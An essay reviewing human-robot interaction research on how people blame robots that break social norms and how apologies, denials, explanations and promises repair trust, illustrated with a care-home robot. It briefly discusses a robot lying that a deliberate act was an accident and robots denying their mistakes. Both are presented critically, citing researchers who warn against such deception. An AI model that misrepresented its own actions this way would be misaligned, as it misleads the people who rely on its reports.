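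Choosing who dies is very different from showing good manners in a lounge, so it's uncertain how much of this applies there. If it does, residents might forgive a nurse who hesitated to push through a group of people to reach someone who had fallen, but blame a robot that politely waited for the group to move.

Other studies disagree about whether people generally blame robots less than humans. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) varied whether an agent had the relevant knowledge and whether its action led to harm. People blamed robots somewhat less than humans in nearly every case. They also blamed robots less when harm occurred than when it didn't, whereas they tend to blame humans more when the outcome is bad. By contrast, *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that breaking a norm increased blame equally for humans and machines.

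Meier and colleagues also found that when people blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less. This might help explain the strange effect of harm in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. Once someone has been hurt, people may look for a human to hold responsible, which leaves less blame for the robot. Neither study tested that explanation.

People read attitudes into a robot's behaviour even when they know it follows a program. In *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, people inferred what an agent believed from how it behaved, even when somebody had clearly assigned the behaviour, and they did this more strongly with robots than with humans. In *Perceived Morality of Robot and Human*, Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) gave different backstories to robots that had done something wrong. People credited the robots described as having emotions with more moral knowledge than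 the other robots. A care home that introduces its robot as a friend with feelings may therefore lead residents to think the robot knew that taking someone's mug was wrong.

### Robots on the pavement

Delivery robots break norms among people who never agreed to be in an experiment. McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, complains that they too often don't understand the rules of the road or the pavement. *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reports that a cluster of robots from the company Coco clogged a pavement in Chicago in late summer 2026. Coco apologised and said an error had made several robots change route at once as they left their station. A woman out running filmed them and captioned the video "Run route was crowded this morning." Much like the people who laughed at NAO,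 she lost little and made a joke of it.

Pedestrians often just make room for robots. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), researchers walked beside delivery robots in crowded streets and saw people continually give way to the robots, which seldom gave way in return. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes the same one-sided adjustment in earlier studies, including one in Tallinn where passers-by helped robots that were stuck in snow. The Tallinn researchers thought the robots' cute appearance encouraged people to help.

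People treated the robots differently from other pedestrians. The researchers who walked beside the robots saw people touch them freely, play with their antennas and open the food compartments of parked robots. People also seemed to care more about keeping their distance from one another than from the robots.

Reactions also depended on how much of a hurry people were in. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) compares a central business district with a slower, more residential area. In the business district, pedestrians walking fast and looking at their phones encountered knee-high robots, which led to abrupt stops and near-collisions. A restaurant owner there said that office workers on their lunch break don't want delays. In the residential area, many families, cyclists and older people were curious about the robots or sympathetic to them.

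These field studies show how people behave outside the laboratory, but they have no comparison group. They also can't show why a particular person stepped aside. She may have been happy to help, may have wanted to avoid a collision, or may have been annoyed but in too much of a hurry to complain. Someone in a wheelchair may have had no room to move aside. A robot that learns only from objections would treat every silent detour around it as permission to keep going.

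## What apologies, explanations and promises achieve

A nurse who walks between residents who are talking usually says sorry, one of them says "that's all right", and the conversation continues. In *Relations in Public* (1971), the sociologist Erving Goffman called such exchanges remedial. The person who broke the rule tries to change what the act means, so that the others can accept something that could look like disrespect. The offended person then signals whether the attempt was good enough.

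Goffman described three kinds of remedy. An account explains the act in a way that reduces blame, as when the nurse calls out that someone has fallen. In an apology, she in effect splits herself into a part that broke the rule and a part that sides with the residents and condemns the breach. In a full apology, she shows embarrassment, makes clear that she knows what she should have done, and may promise to do better or offer to make up for the harm. A request comes before the act. If she asks "May I squeeze through?", the residents can grant her a favour instead of having a breach to forgive.

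A robot can easily say the words of an apology, explanation or promise, but people may not believe that a machine with a scripted "sorry" is on their side. Researchers study this as trust repair, which covers anything a robot says or does after a breach to restore people's willingness to rely on it. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) defines four spoken repairs and the intended effect of each. Other researchers have also tested compensation and physical correction.

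| Repair | Example after the robot takes Anna's mug | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I took your mug." | Anna forgives the robot |
| Denial | "It wasn't me." | Anna believes that something or someone else is to blame |
| Explanation | "I couldn't read the name on it." | Anna understands what went wrong |
| Promise | "I won't take it again." | Anna thinks about the future instead of the past |
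| Compensation | The robot offers to fetch her a drink. | Anna gets something for her trouble |
| Physical correction | The robot brings the mug back. | The harm ends |

A request, such as asking to get past, may be the most useful of Goffman's remedies for a robot in a crowded lounge, but none of the experiments below tested requests.

### Why the cause of a breach matters

Most of this research relies on attribution theory, which concerns how people explain events and how those explanations affect their reactions. Zhang (2021), in *Sorry, It Was My Fault*, traces the theory to the psychologist Fritz Heider, who distinguished causes within a person from causes in the situation. Bernard Weiner later added distinctions between lasting and temporary causes, and between causes that someone could have controlled and those that no one could.

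Suppose the robot took Anna's mug because sunlight was glaring off the name. That cause is external, temporary and outside the robot's control, so Anna has little reason to expect the robot to take her mug again. If the robot can't read handwriting, the cause is internal and lasting. If it can read her name but ignores it, the cause is also something that the robot or its designers could have controlled, and Anna should trust the robot least in this case. A denial attributes the mistake to something outside the robot. An apology attributes it to the robot itself, and adding a promise presents the cause as temporary.

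The theory also suggests that the best repair depends on whether people see the breach as one of competence or integrity. In 2004, Peter Kim and colleagues showed people videos of a job interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. Viewers trusted her more when she apologised than when she denied the accusation if it was that she hadn't known the tax code, but the reverse was true if it was that she had misfiled on purpose.

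The usual explanation is that people weigh good and bad evidence differently when they judge ability and when they judge integrity. A mathematician who solves a hard problem has shown that she is able, and a slip in addition doesn't change that. But a student who cheats in one exam has shown that he is dishonest, however many exams he sat honestly. Admitting a lapse of ability therefore does little harm compared with admitting a lapse of integrity.

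This rule doesn't always hold even among humans. Zhang cites one study in which eBay buyers found apologies more believable than denials after either kind of breach, and another in which apologies always did better after privacy breaches. Kim and colleagues themselves found that a denial backfires if the truth comes out.

### The robot that broke its promise

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, tested the rule with a robot that people met in person. Eighty-two people each played ten one-minute rounds of a tablet game against a NAO robot called Echo, shooting asteroids for points. Players occasionally received a bonus that they could use either to blast every asteroid on the screen or to freeze their opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the other player, but it did so during that round.

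With half of the people, Echo immediately exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, which made the act look like a competence breach. With the others it celebrated ("Yes! You're immobilized!"), which made it look like an integrity breach. After the round, Echo either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied having pushed the button. In the next round each person received a bonus and could take revenge:

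| How Echo reacted at first | Froze Echo after an apology | Froze Echo after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Said it had hit the wrong button | 3 of 21 people | 6 of 21 people |
| Celebrated | 6 of 20 people | 12 of 20 people |

People gave up points to take revenge, since freezing Echo earned them only about 58 on average, while blasting the asteroids earned about 90. Many of those who froze Echo at the first chance said they had wanted to get back at it, though most people also mentioned strategy. The effect of Echo's first reaction didn't last. When people received their second and third bonuses, those who had seen it celebrate were no more likely to freeze it than those who had heard it blame the wrong button.

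The denial that provoked the most revenge didn't produce the lowest trust ratings after the game. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who heard Echo call the act a mistake rated their trust in it at 3.54 if it then apologised and 2.73 if it denied the act, in line with the accountant study. When Echo had celebrated, trust was higher after a denial than after an apology, also in line with that study, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Sebo and colleagues suggest that revenge was an immediate emotional response, while the questionnaire gave people time to reflect.

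The wording of Echo's responses complicates the comparison. A robot that celebrates freezing someone and then denies freezing them contradicts itself, which is a second offence. The apologies also differed, because Echo admitted breaking its promise ("I promised I wouldn't, and I did") only in the one that followed the celebration, not in the one for the wrong button. That may be why people who heard the admission agreed more strongly that Echo had lied, at 6.50 out of 7 compared with 5.05. Naming the rule made it the better apology by Goffman's standards, but also reminded people that Echo had broken that rule.

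Twenty people reported that they had promised Echo not to freeze it either. Even though Echo had broken its own promise, 90% of them never froze it, compared with about half of the others. Nobody assigned them to make a promise, so those who did may simply have been trusting people.

Given these results, a designer might be tempted to have a robot pass off deliberate behaviour as an accident. If engineers have set the care-home robot to ignore names to make it faster, Anna might accept "I misread the name" more readily than the truth. Sebo and colleagues warn against this deception, which would mislead people about what the robot can do and could destroy their trust if they found out.

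### Compared with saying nothing

Echo always either apologised or denied, so the experiment can't show whether an apology is better than silence. Zhang included silence. In an online experiment, students watched videos of a NAO robot working as a healthcare assistant and imagined that they were the person asking it about a prescription. The robot gave a partly wrong answer, gave an irrelevant one or didn't respond. It then apologised and blamed itself, apologised and blamed something else, denied responsibility, or said nothing about the failure. Each student saw up to three videos, which gave 743 usable responses. The table combines the three kinds of failure:

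| What the robot did after failing | Trust in its competence (1–11) | Trust in its integrity (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Apologised and blamed itself | 7.69 | 4.71 |
| Apologised and blamed something else | 7.60 | 4.53 |
| Said nothing | 7.56 | 4.64 |
| Denied responsibility | 7.27 | 4.25 |

Denial was worse than silence for trust in the robot's integrity, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. For trust in its competence, the difference was too small to be sure of. The thesis didn't test apologies against silence, but their averages are almost the same, so apologies look good in this study mainly when compared with denials.

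The results also fit poorly with the idea, from attribution theory, that apologies work by changing how people explain a failure. Students who thought the cause of the failure was temporary did trust the robot more, although this explained only about 8% of the variation in trust. But apologies didn't make the cause seem any more temporary than silence did, and denials didn't make it seem any more external. Zhang suggests that words may not be enough unless the robot's behaviour also improves.

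Viewers also didn't clearly separate competence from integrity. Zhang expected them to treat all three failures as competence breaches because the failures were technical. Yet partly wrong answers lowered trust in the robot's integrity more than missing answers did (4.35 compared with 4.71), perhaps because an almost correct answer is harder to catch and so seems more like a trick. Viewers who rated the robot as more competent also tended to rate it as having more integrity. Zhang still concludes that people saw the wrong and irrelevant answers as competence breaches, because apologies repaired trust better than denials. That conclusion assumes the accountant study's rule holds, but the eBay and privacy studies suggest that apologies can work better than denials after either kind of breach.

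The distinction was clearer in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf that compared apology, denial and compensation. Integrity breaches damaged people's moral trust in the robot more, and competence breaches affected their trust in its performance. Denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation after both kinds of breach. Together with Zhang's results and the revenge against Echo, this is a fairly good reason, apart from the dishonesty, not to build robots that deny what they did.

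The best evidence on whether repairs work comes from a meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants, summarised by the University of Michigan School of Information. It compared attempting a repair with attempting none. Repairs had a small overall effect on trust and limited success in making robots seem trustworthy again. Apologies and explanations did best. The average across all strategies may understate the effect of those two, but the findings give little reason to think that a well-chosen apology or explanation will undo a breach.

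### More likeable but less capable

A small effect on trust can hide larger disagreements about what people trust a robot to do. In *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021) showed 326 people a video of a wheeled robot guiding someone through a university building. The robot left the lift on the wrong floor, looked around and determined that it had to go back. Depending on the version, it apologised, explained how it could tell this was the wrong floor and what it would do about it, did both, or did neither.

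| Average rating | With an apology | Without | With the mistake identified | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.38 | no clear difference | |
| Capability (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.81 | 3.78 | 3.60 |
| Intention to use it (1–7) | 4.57 | 4.24 | no clear difference | |

An apology made the robot more likeable and made people more willing to use it, but it also made the robot seem less capable. When the robot identified the mistake, it seemed more capable, but people's willingness to use it did not change. The two effects on perceived capability seem to be additive, so a robot that does both should seem about as capable as one that says nothing, and more likeable.

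These differences are all small, and the one for intention was barely statistically significant. The stakes were also low, since the worst outcome was a short delay. Cameron and colleagues suggest that capability might matter more to people if a mistake had more serious consequences.

Making people more willing to use the robot isn't obviously a success, either. The apology didn't improve the robot's navigation, and people who heard it rated the robot as less capable but were more willing to follow it. This is harmless for a guide that sometimes gets out on the wrong floor, but it would be dangerous if a repair made people rely more on a robot that hands out medication without making the robot more reliable.

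Many people laughed when a robot said "oops" after bumping into a table, so designers may wonder whether robots should joke about their mistakes. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, plan to test this with 160 people. They expect humour to help after a slow delivery but to lose its advantage, or even backfire, after a more serious error. They have no results yet, and their design lacks a comparison group that hears no apology.

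### The third mistake

People who live with a robot will see it fail more than once. Esterwood built a simulated warehouse where a person and a robot process ten boxes together. The robot presents each box, and the person checks whether its serial number matches the one on a screen. Each wrong box wastes time and can lose the team a point.

*Robot* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and tried to repair the damage with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After the third mistake, none of the four had fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity. Esterwood reports that apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, and denials did worst.

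Esterwood and Lionel Robert's experiment measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so the repairs could have failed from the start. It therefore doesn't show that the limit is three mistakes, although Robert summed it up as "three strikes and you're out". In a related experiment that measured trust after each mistake, the choice of repair made a significant difference only after the second mistake. It may also be too much to expect a repair to restore full trust in a robot that keeps bringing the wrong box, because someone who doubts its ability after seeing three errors in a short task is probably right.

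Different mistakes may do more damage than the same mistake repeated. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, people rated a robot as less intelligent after two different failures than after the same failure twice, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure. The researchers suggest that people attribute a repeated failure to one faulty part but see varied failures as a sign that the whole robot is unreliable. A resident might therefore tolerate a robot that always misreads names more easily than one that misreads a name one day and blocks the television the next.

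A robot's appearance also matters. In another of Esterwood's experiments, people thought a human-like robot had less integrity than a machine-like one after an apology, denial or promise. Like the expressive robot in Topoglu and colleagues' study, a robot that looks human may lead people to expect more than it can deliver.

### Promises that the robot can't keep

A promise is the riskiest of the honest repairs because the robot's later behaviour can prove it false. In one experiment in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, a robot that promised to do better regained more trust than one that only explained its failure. But *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of a robot whose words and gestures didn't match, found that breaking a promise lowered trust significantly more than a general apology did.

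A promise helps only if the robot really will behave differently, and many robots can't. Spoken corrections don't update Hi Robot's models, so a robot built like it has no basis for promising not to pick up the same bowl tomorrow. Even Echo's apology for pushing the wrong button ended with an assurance that it wouldn't happen again. Designers could easily include such a line in a standard apology out of politeness, and the robot would then make a promise every time it apologized.

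### When to speak

The timing of an apology, explanation or promise may also affect how well it works. Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people badly and then, in a simulated emergency, ask them to follow it instead of the marked exit signs. The robot tried to repair trust either straight after its mistake or during the emergency. More people followed it when it waited until the emergency. The study measured what people did, whereas most results in this area come from questionnaires.

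The robot's apology to Anna might therefore do more good the next time it reaches for a mug in front of her than right after it has taken hers. But an apology for rudeness is also meant to acknowledge the person who has just suffered it. A nurse who interrupted two residents and apologised only when she next needed a favour would make things worse.

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested an explanation given during the breach itself. Thirty-eight people played a 20-minute computer game in which they fought fires in a building with a robot teammate. Halfway through, they called the robot to a fire that they couldn't put out alone, and it refused to come for 30 seconds. Half of the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot first had to help someone evacuate. The game asked them at intervals how much they trusted the robot, from 1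 to 10:

| | Before the refusal | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly reduced the initial loss of trust, but by the end the players who received it had regained nearly all of their trust, while the others had regained about half. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to being refused and consider the reason only later. If so, a designer who measured trust right after an explanation would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

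The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. On a longer questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, trust fell by 6.4 points out of 100 without the explanation and by 5.8 with it. Only the larger drop was statistically significant, but the two drops are nearly the same size. "I'm busy" is also a rude thing to say to someone facing a fire, so part of the difference may be due to the rudeness rather than the lack of an explanation. A fairer comparison would have used a polite refusal that gave no reason.

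Still, this is one of the few experiments in which the robot had a good reason for what it did. Its explanation is what Goffman would call an account, and the care-home robot could give one when it drives between two residents to reach someone who has fallen. Without it, the residents may just think the robot is rude. An account helps less when the true reason reflects badly on the robot. In a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen, which Webb and colleagues cite, explanations repaired trust best when the robot blamed outside causes and worst when it admitted a failure of integrity. An honest robot has to give whichever explanation is true, even if another would repair more trust.

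### Showing that it has noticed

A robot can repair a breach only if it knows that something went wrong. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* varied how much the robot seemed to know. Fifty-four people each solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. During three of the puzzles the robot failed: it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as though it had picked up a piece. It then did one of three things:

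- It carried on without a word.
- It said that something might have gone wrong, apologised for any trouble, and asked the person to make any fixes.
- It named the mistake and apologised, and if a piece was missing or in the wrong place, it fixed the problem itself.

When a piece was misplaced or missing, people trusted the robot more if it showed that it had noticed. A vague apology worked about as well as a specific one with a correction. This is encouraging because a robot will often know only that people seem unhappy. Some people liked being asked to help, but others complained that the robot was handing them its own work. When the robot stayed silent, people were unsure whether to step in.

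The full response combined an apology, an explanation and a physical correction, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The paper cites an experiment by Lane and colleagues that looked at correction more directly. In that experiment, robots that fixed their mistakes without asking permission restored trust better than robots that waited for approval or didn't react.

Acknowledging the 15-second freeze brought no clear benefit. Many people hadn't thought of it as much of a failure, and one described it as "processing time". People could easily see social breaches the same way. If the robot apologises every time it comes within a metre of someone, it will interrupt people who hadn't minded, and the apologies may be more annoying than anything else it does.

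### Wrong boxes and bad manners

Most of these robots made errors they could still correct, such as bringing the wrong box, going to the wrong floor or misplacing a puzzle piece. A robot can move the piece or return Anna's mug, but it can't undo interrupting two residents' conversation. It can only say something afterwards, and the experiments give little idea of what a robot should say after it has been rude. The closest cases are Echo's broken promise and the refusal in the burning building, but in both the robot made people lose something in a game.

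Trust may also be the wrong thing to measure. A resident whom the robot has interrupted may still trust it to bring her tea, but want to know whether it understands that it was rude. On Goffman's account, an apology addresses this by affirming the rule to everyone within earshot. None of these experiments measured whether people thought the robot accepted the rule, or whether bystanders took the rule more seriously after hearing it apologise. Jackson and Williams found that a robot's careless question may weaken a norm, so an apology could plausibly strengthen one, but that remains a guess.

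Several of the studies took place online, where people judged a failure that happened to someone else or to a character on a screen. What people say about trust is also an uncertain guide to what they will do. A resident may tell a researcher that she has forgiven the robot and still keep her mug out of its reach. People who took revenge on Echo at the first opportunity rated it as less trustworthy (2.70 compared with 3.27), but the link was fairly weak.

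The experiments were also short. The puzzle task took about half an hour, the firefighting game about 20 minutes, and the guide-robot video less than two minutes. They can't show how a resident would react to the same apology for the same interruption every afternoon for a month.

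## From noticing a breach to behaving differently

If a robot interrupts someone every afternoon, its apologies soon mean little unless the interruptions stop. To stop them, the robot has to notice that something went wrong, work out which of its actions caused it, acknowledge it, undo what harm it can, revise the norm or the weight it gives that norm, and check on later trips that the change worked. No system described here does all six with real people.

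### Reading faces

Because many residents won't tell the robot what they think of it, researchers have trained detectors on involuntary signals such as laughs, frowns, glances and pauses. In the ERR@HRI competitions, teams test their detectors on the same recordings and try to beat a baseline published by the organisers.

The first competition, *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024), supplied data from 700 minutes of conversation between 23 employees and a robot wellbeing coach. Annotators marked when the robot made a mistake, such as interrupting, and when the person looked awkward. The baseline detector correctly judged whether the robot was making a mistake 71% of the time. A detector that never reported a mistake would have been right about 83% of the time, but it would have missed every mistake. The robot was making no mistake during about two thirds of the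 time that people looked awkward. Some of that awkwardness may have been a delayed reaction to an earlier mistake, but people also feel awkward for other reasons.

In the next round, 42 people talked with a robot or voice assistant that ran on a large language model. Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, counted errors in two ways. From the system's perspective, an error was a departure from how the designers meant the robot to behave. From the user's perspective, it was anything that made the person break in to correct the robot. The second definition suits norms better, because a robot can be rude while working exactly as designed. In the test recordings, the baseline detector caught 39.5% of the errors under the first definition (34 of 86) and raised 163 false alarms, or nearly one a minute. Under the second, it caught 29% (9 of 31), with 97 false alarms. A robot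 that apologised at every one of these alarms would annoy people with needless apologies. Two teams did better than the baseline.

The latest round used webcam videos of people watching clips, most of which showed a robot or a person failing at something. Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) report in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* that the baseline was barely better than guessing at detecting from a viewer's face whether the clip contained a failure. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to clips with and without failures, was 50.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. A second task was to detect whether viewers expected a scene to end badly before they saw the ending. The baseline's AUC on this task was 0.56, meaning it had a 56% chance of scoring a random viewer who expected a bad ending above a random viewer who didn't, compared with 50% for guessing. Three teams beat the baseline in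 at least one task.

Detectors that use people's faces to spot a robot's mistakes may fail more because the faces show too little than because the detectors are poor. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, had 40 people talk about recipes with a robot that sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, or gave too much or too little information. After each exchange, people pressed a button to show whether they thought the robot had made a mistake. The best detector had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, although the same method reached 0.78 on short clips of people looking obviously confused. Seventeen human raters who watched 20 of the exchanges without sound were right 56% of the time, but would have been right 70% of the time by always answering "no mistake".

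So people often noticed the mistakes but didn't show it. The button may have contributed, since someone who can press it to report a mistake has less reason to frown. The robot also never responded to anyone's expression. Norm violations may be even harder to detect from people's reactions. Janssens and colleagues cite an earlier detector by Trung and colleagues that used head and shoulder movements and was less effective when the robot violated a social norm than when it had a technical fault.

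Learning how a particular person reacts seems to help a robot detect its own errors. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, used a camera worn on the neck to reconstruct facial expressions from below the chin. This method detected robot errors better than standard video methods, especially when the detector had learned from the same person. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports success when models were tested on people they had learned from, but includes no tests on strangers. A care-home robot sees the same residents every day, so it could learn how each reacts, though few would agree to wear a camera.

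### From a reaction to a cause

A reaction can show that the robot did something unexpected, but a frown looks much the same whether the robot has interrupted someone, taken her mug or come too close. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, found further complications when they left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for three weeks. Forty-nine people used it, and they reacted to 42 of its 43 errors. They did many of the same things when there was no error:

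| Behaviour | Share of errors that drew it | Share of interactions that included it outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Looking shocked | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because an interaction lasted about five minutes and an error was usually much shorter. A smile is therefore still some evidence of an error, but friends, phones and passers-by also made people smile. Grimaces and helping hands are much better evidence, though people didn't grimace at most errors.

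Some people also reacted to things the robot did on purpose but that they thought were mistakes, such as taking two cups at a time so that the coffee wouldn't be too hot to hold. Others smiled or gave a thumbs up when the robot managed a step it had previously got wrong. Timing is also a problem because people took 19 seconds on average to react. In that time, a care-home robot moving at half a metre per second would travel more than nine metres and might pass several other people.

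Speech narrows down the cause better than facial expressions do. When groups used the coffee robot, they said something informative about 96% of its errors, such as that it had dropped the capsule, compared with 15% when people used it alone. Residents may also complain about a robot more readily to each other than to the robot. But a robot that listened in on their conversations for complaints about, say, its interruptions would be breaking another norm.

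### Acknowledging and undoing

A robot can acknowledge a problem before it knows the cause, since a vague apology worked about as well as a specific one in the puzzle experiment. To undo the harm, though, it has to know what the harm was. The coffee robot could correct the errors that the researchers had programmed into it, but not the unplanned ones. In one case it dropped a capsule, made the loading movements anyway, and brewed a cup of hot water. Of 22 errors that the robot didn't fix at once, 14 drew further reactions, which often became more explicit as the consequences grew. A robot that misses the first frown may therefore get a clearer signal later, but only after annoying people more.

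People also tried to undo the harm themselves. The robot couldn't recognise their help, and sometimes the help caused another error. If a resident takes Anna's mug from the robot and puts it back on the shelf, the robot needs to recognise that someone has solved the problem, or it may go and fetch the mug again.

### The apologetic agent

Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023), in *AI apology*, built a simulated agent that connects an apology to a change in behaviour. It has a main task and several other objectives, each of which covers something a person might mind. Their method, called Act-Assess-Apologise, repeats three stages:

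1. The agent acts according to its current priorities.
2. It checks whether the user has become upset, and whether its last action moved any objective into a bad state. If both happened at the same step, it blames itself for that objective.
3. It apologises, names the harm, gives the objective a higher priority and tells the user about the change.

The agent changes its behaviour by adjusting thresholds, whereas a robot that learns from a push adjusts weights. Each objective has a threshold, and the agent tries to meet all the thresholds before it maximises anything, so nobody has to decide how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. Suppose a quick route scores 47 for the task but runs over the cat's tail, which scores −50 for the cat. A longer route scores 35 for the task and spares the cat, but leaves a table out of place. If the thresholds for the cat and the table are both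 −50, the lowest possible score, both routes pass and the agent takes the quick one. An apology raises the cat's threshold to 0, and then only the longer route passes.

In the tests, the agent had to collect rubbish in two simulated living rooms without displacing the table or disturbing the cat. It could not finish without doing at least one of these. Simulated users minded about the table, the cat, both or neither. The agent first trained for 4,000 rounds with different sets of thresholds, which gave it a policy for each set of priorities. It then stopped learning, and apologies only switched it between these policies.

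With every user who cared about only one thing, the agent did significantly better on that thing after apologising. But in one room it often protected the table by abandoning the rubbish. With four of the eight starting sets of thresholds, its task completion rate fell by 70 percentage points. Harland and colleagues consider it desirable for an agent to stop when finishing would do serious harm. But for a robot that fetches mugs, abandoning the task would be the same failure that NormAct found in models that interrupted nobody but never asked for directions.

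The agent had no policy that would satisfy the user who cared about both the table and the cat. In the second room, it protected the table but ran over the cat's tail in every round. It apologised 800 times, the maximum possible, and 99% of its apologies counted as accurate, so it could identify what it had done wrong but could not avoid doing it again.

These results also come from a much easier setting than a care home. The agent could read the user's mood perfectly, and nothing else upset the user. Designers must also list in advance every objective that someone might care about. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland proposes using the same kind of adjustment after training to follow preferences that differ between people and change over time. That would suit a care home whose residents change, but the robot still couldn't apologise for something its designers never thought of.

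### Checking before acting

A robot that catches a breach before committing it doesn't need to repair it. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for mismatches between the assumptions behind an instruction and what the robot can verify. A language model lists those assumptions and the evidence that would test them. The robot then checks its sensors, connected devices and any rules it has, and the language model discards suspected mismatches that the evidence doesn't support. If several problems remain, the system prioritizes safety, then norms, then conflicts between users, then efficiency. Depending on the problem, the robot might ask for permission, refuse, suggest an alternative or help people negotiate.

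For example, if someone tells the robot to enter a room with a "Do Not Disturb" sign on the door, it asks for permission first. Zhang and colleagues tested ten such scenes five times each and compared the system's decisions with labels that three annotators had agreed on:

| Decisions that matched the annotators' (out of 50) | Type of problem | Whether to step in before acting | Choice of repair |
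|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 44 | 43 | 42 |
| Language model alone, without checking evidence | 23 | 21 | 22 |
| Reacting only after something has gone wrong | 14 | 5 | 16 |

The last comparison is a little unfair, because a system that waits for failures can hardly step in before them. The gap between the first two rows is more informative and suggests that checking evidence matters a great deal. The full system did worst when users disagreed, with 3 correct results out of 5 in each of two scenes. In one, a parent and a child argued over the television, and in the other, a patient wanted to stop a treatment that a doctor wanted to continue.

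Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with annotators, not whether anyone felt better treated. The system also needs to have the norm already, along with some sign that it applies. It is much easier to check for a notice on a door than to tell whether two people in armchairs are in the middle of a conversation. The system doesn't revise its norms afterwards, so it would complement the apologetic agent rather than replace it.

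### Asking for help

When a robot doesn't have enough evidence to decide what to do, it can ask a person for help. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tested this at a university in Sydney with a robot that looked like a delivery robot. It stopped at a puddle full of leaves and opened a pair of lenses like binoculars. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw the puddle highlighted on a screen, with a message that the robot was unsure and needed help. Two researchers secretly controlled the robot.

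In 15.5 hours, people helped on 29 occasions, mostly by telling the robot that it could go ahead. Judging by average foot traffic, about 13,000 people passed by. Some hadn't noticed the robot or didn't realise it needed help, while others thought they shouldn't touch someone else's property. The researchers avoided a spoken request because they didn't want bystanders to feel obliged to help. In a care home, a direct question to a resident who is already looking at the robot would probably work better.

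Yu and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who had engaged with the robot. Ten trusted it more after seeing it stuck at a puddle, six said this made no real difference, and one trusted it less. Several took its request as a sign of intelligence. A person was driving the robot, and nothing bystanders told it changed what it could do, but five interviewees believed it was gathering information to improve, and one expected that it could "probably resolve it itself" next time.

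### One trip through the lounge

Suppose the care-home robot carries Anna's mug to Tom, drives between two residents who are talking, and detects a frown from one of them. It has logged a frown on 40% of trips through a conversation but only 10% of trips around one, so about a quarter of the frowns on trips through conversations would have happened anyway. The apologetic agent makes no such comparison, although Harland and colleagues suggest it could learn from occasions when the same act upset nobody.

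The frown might also be about the mug. The robot asks, "Did I interrupt you?" and one of the residents says yes. It apologises for driving between them and moves out of the way, which is all it can do to undo the harm. Nobody has mentioned the mug, so the robot learns nothing about that breach.

Next, the robot raises its threshold for interruptions, so that it drives between people who are talking only if there is no other route. It now takes the detour even if a moved sofa makes it longer, which the engineer's fixed penalty couldn't ensure. But it would also take the detour on its way to someone who had fallen, unless an engineer had ranked emergencies above avoiding interruptions.

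The log will show whether the robot goes around conversations on later trips, as long as the robot recognises them. It is harder to check whether the residents are satisfied. If the robot still drew frowns on 40% of trips, as before, the chance of six trips in a row without one would be 0.6^6, or about 5%. If the change had worked and cut the rate to 10%, the chance would be 0.9^6, or about 53%. Six trips without a frown are therefore good evidence of success, but even after a successful change there is about a 47% chance of at least one frown in six trips. A robot that revised its norms after every frown would keep changing them unnecessarily, so it should compare frown rates over many trips or ask the residents again.

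### Whether a machine can apologise

The robot in this example uses the words of an apology, but some philosophers would say that it hasn't apologised. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on apologies by machines, lists twelve components of an effective human apology. They include accepting responsibility, admitting that the act was morally wrong, and regret, meaning a wish that the offence had not happened. On one view described in the review, an apology also tests whether the offender has any moral capacity. If the robot has no feelings, it can't regret anything, and "I feel awful about this" would be false. It is also unclear whether the robot can take responsibility, because engineers chose its priorities and the care home decided to use it. An apology from the robot could distract residents from the people who should answer for what it does.

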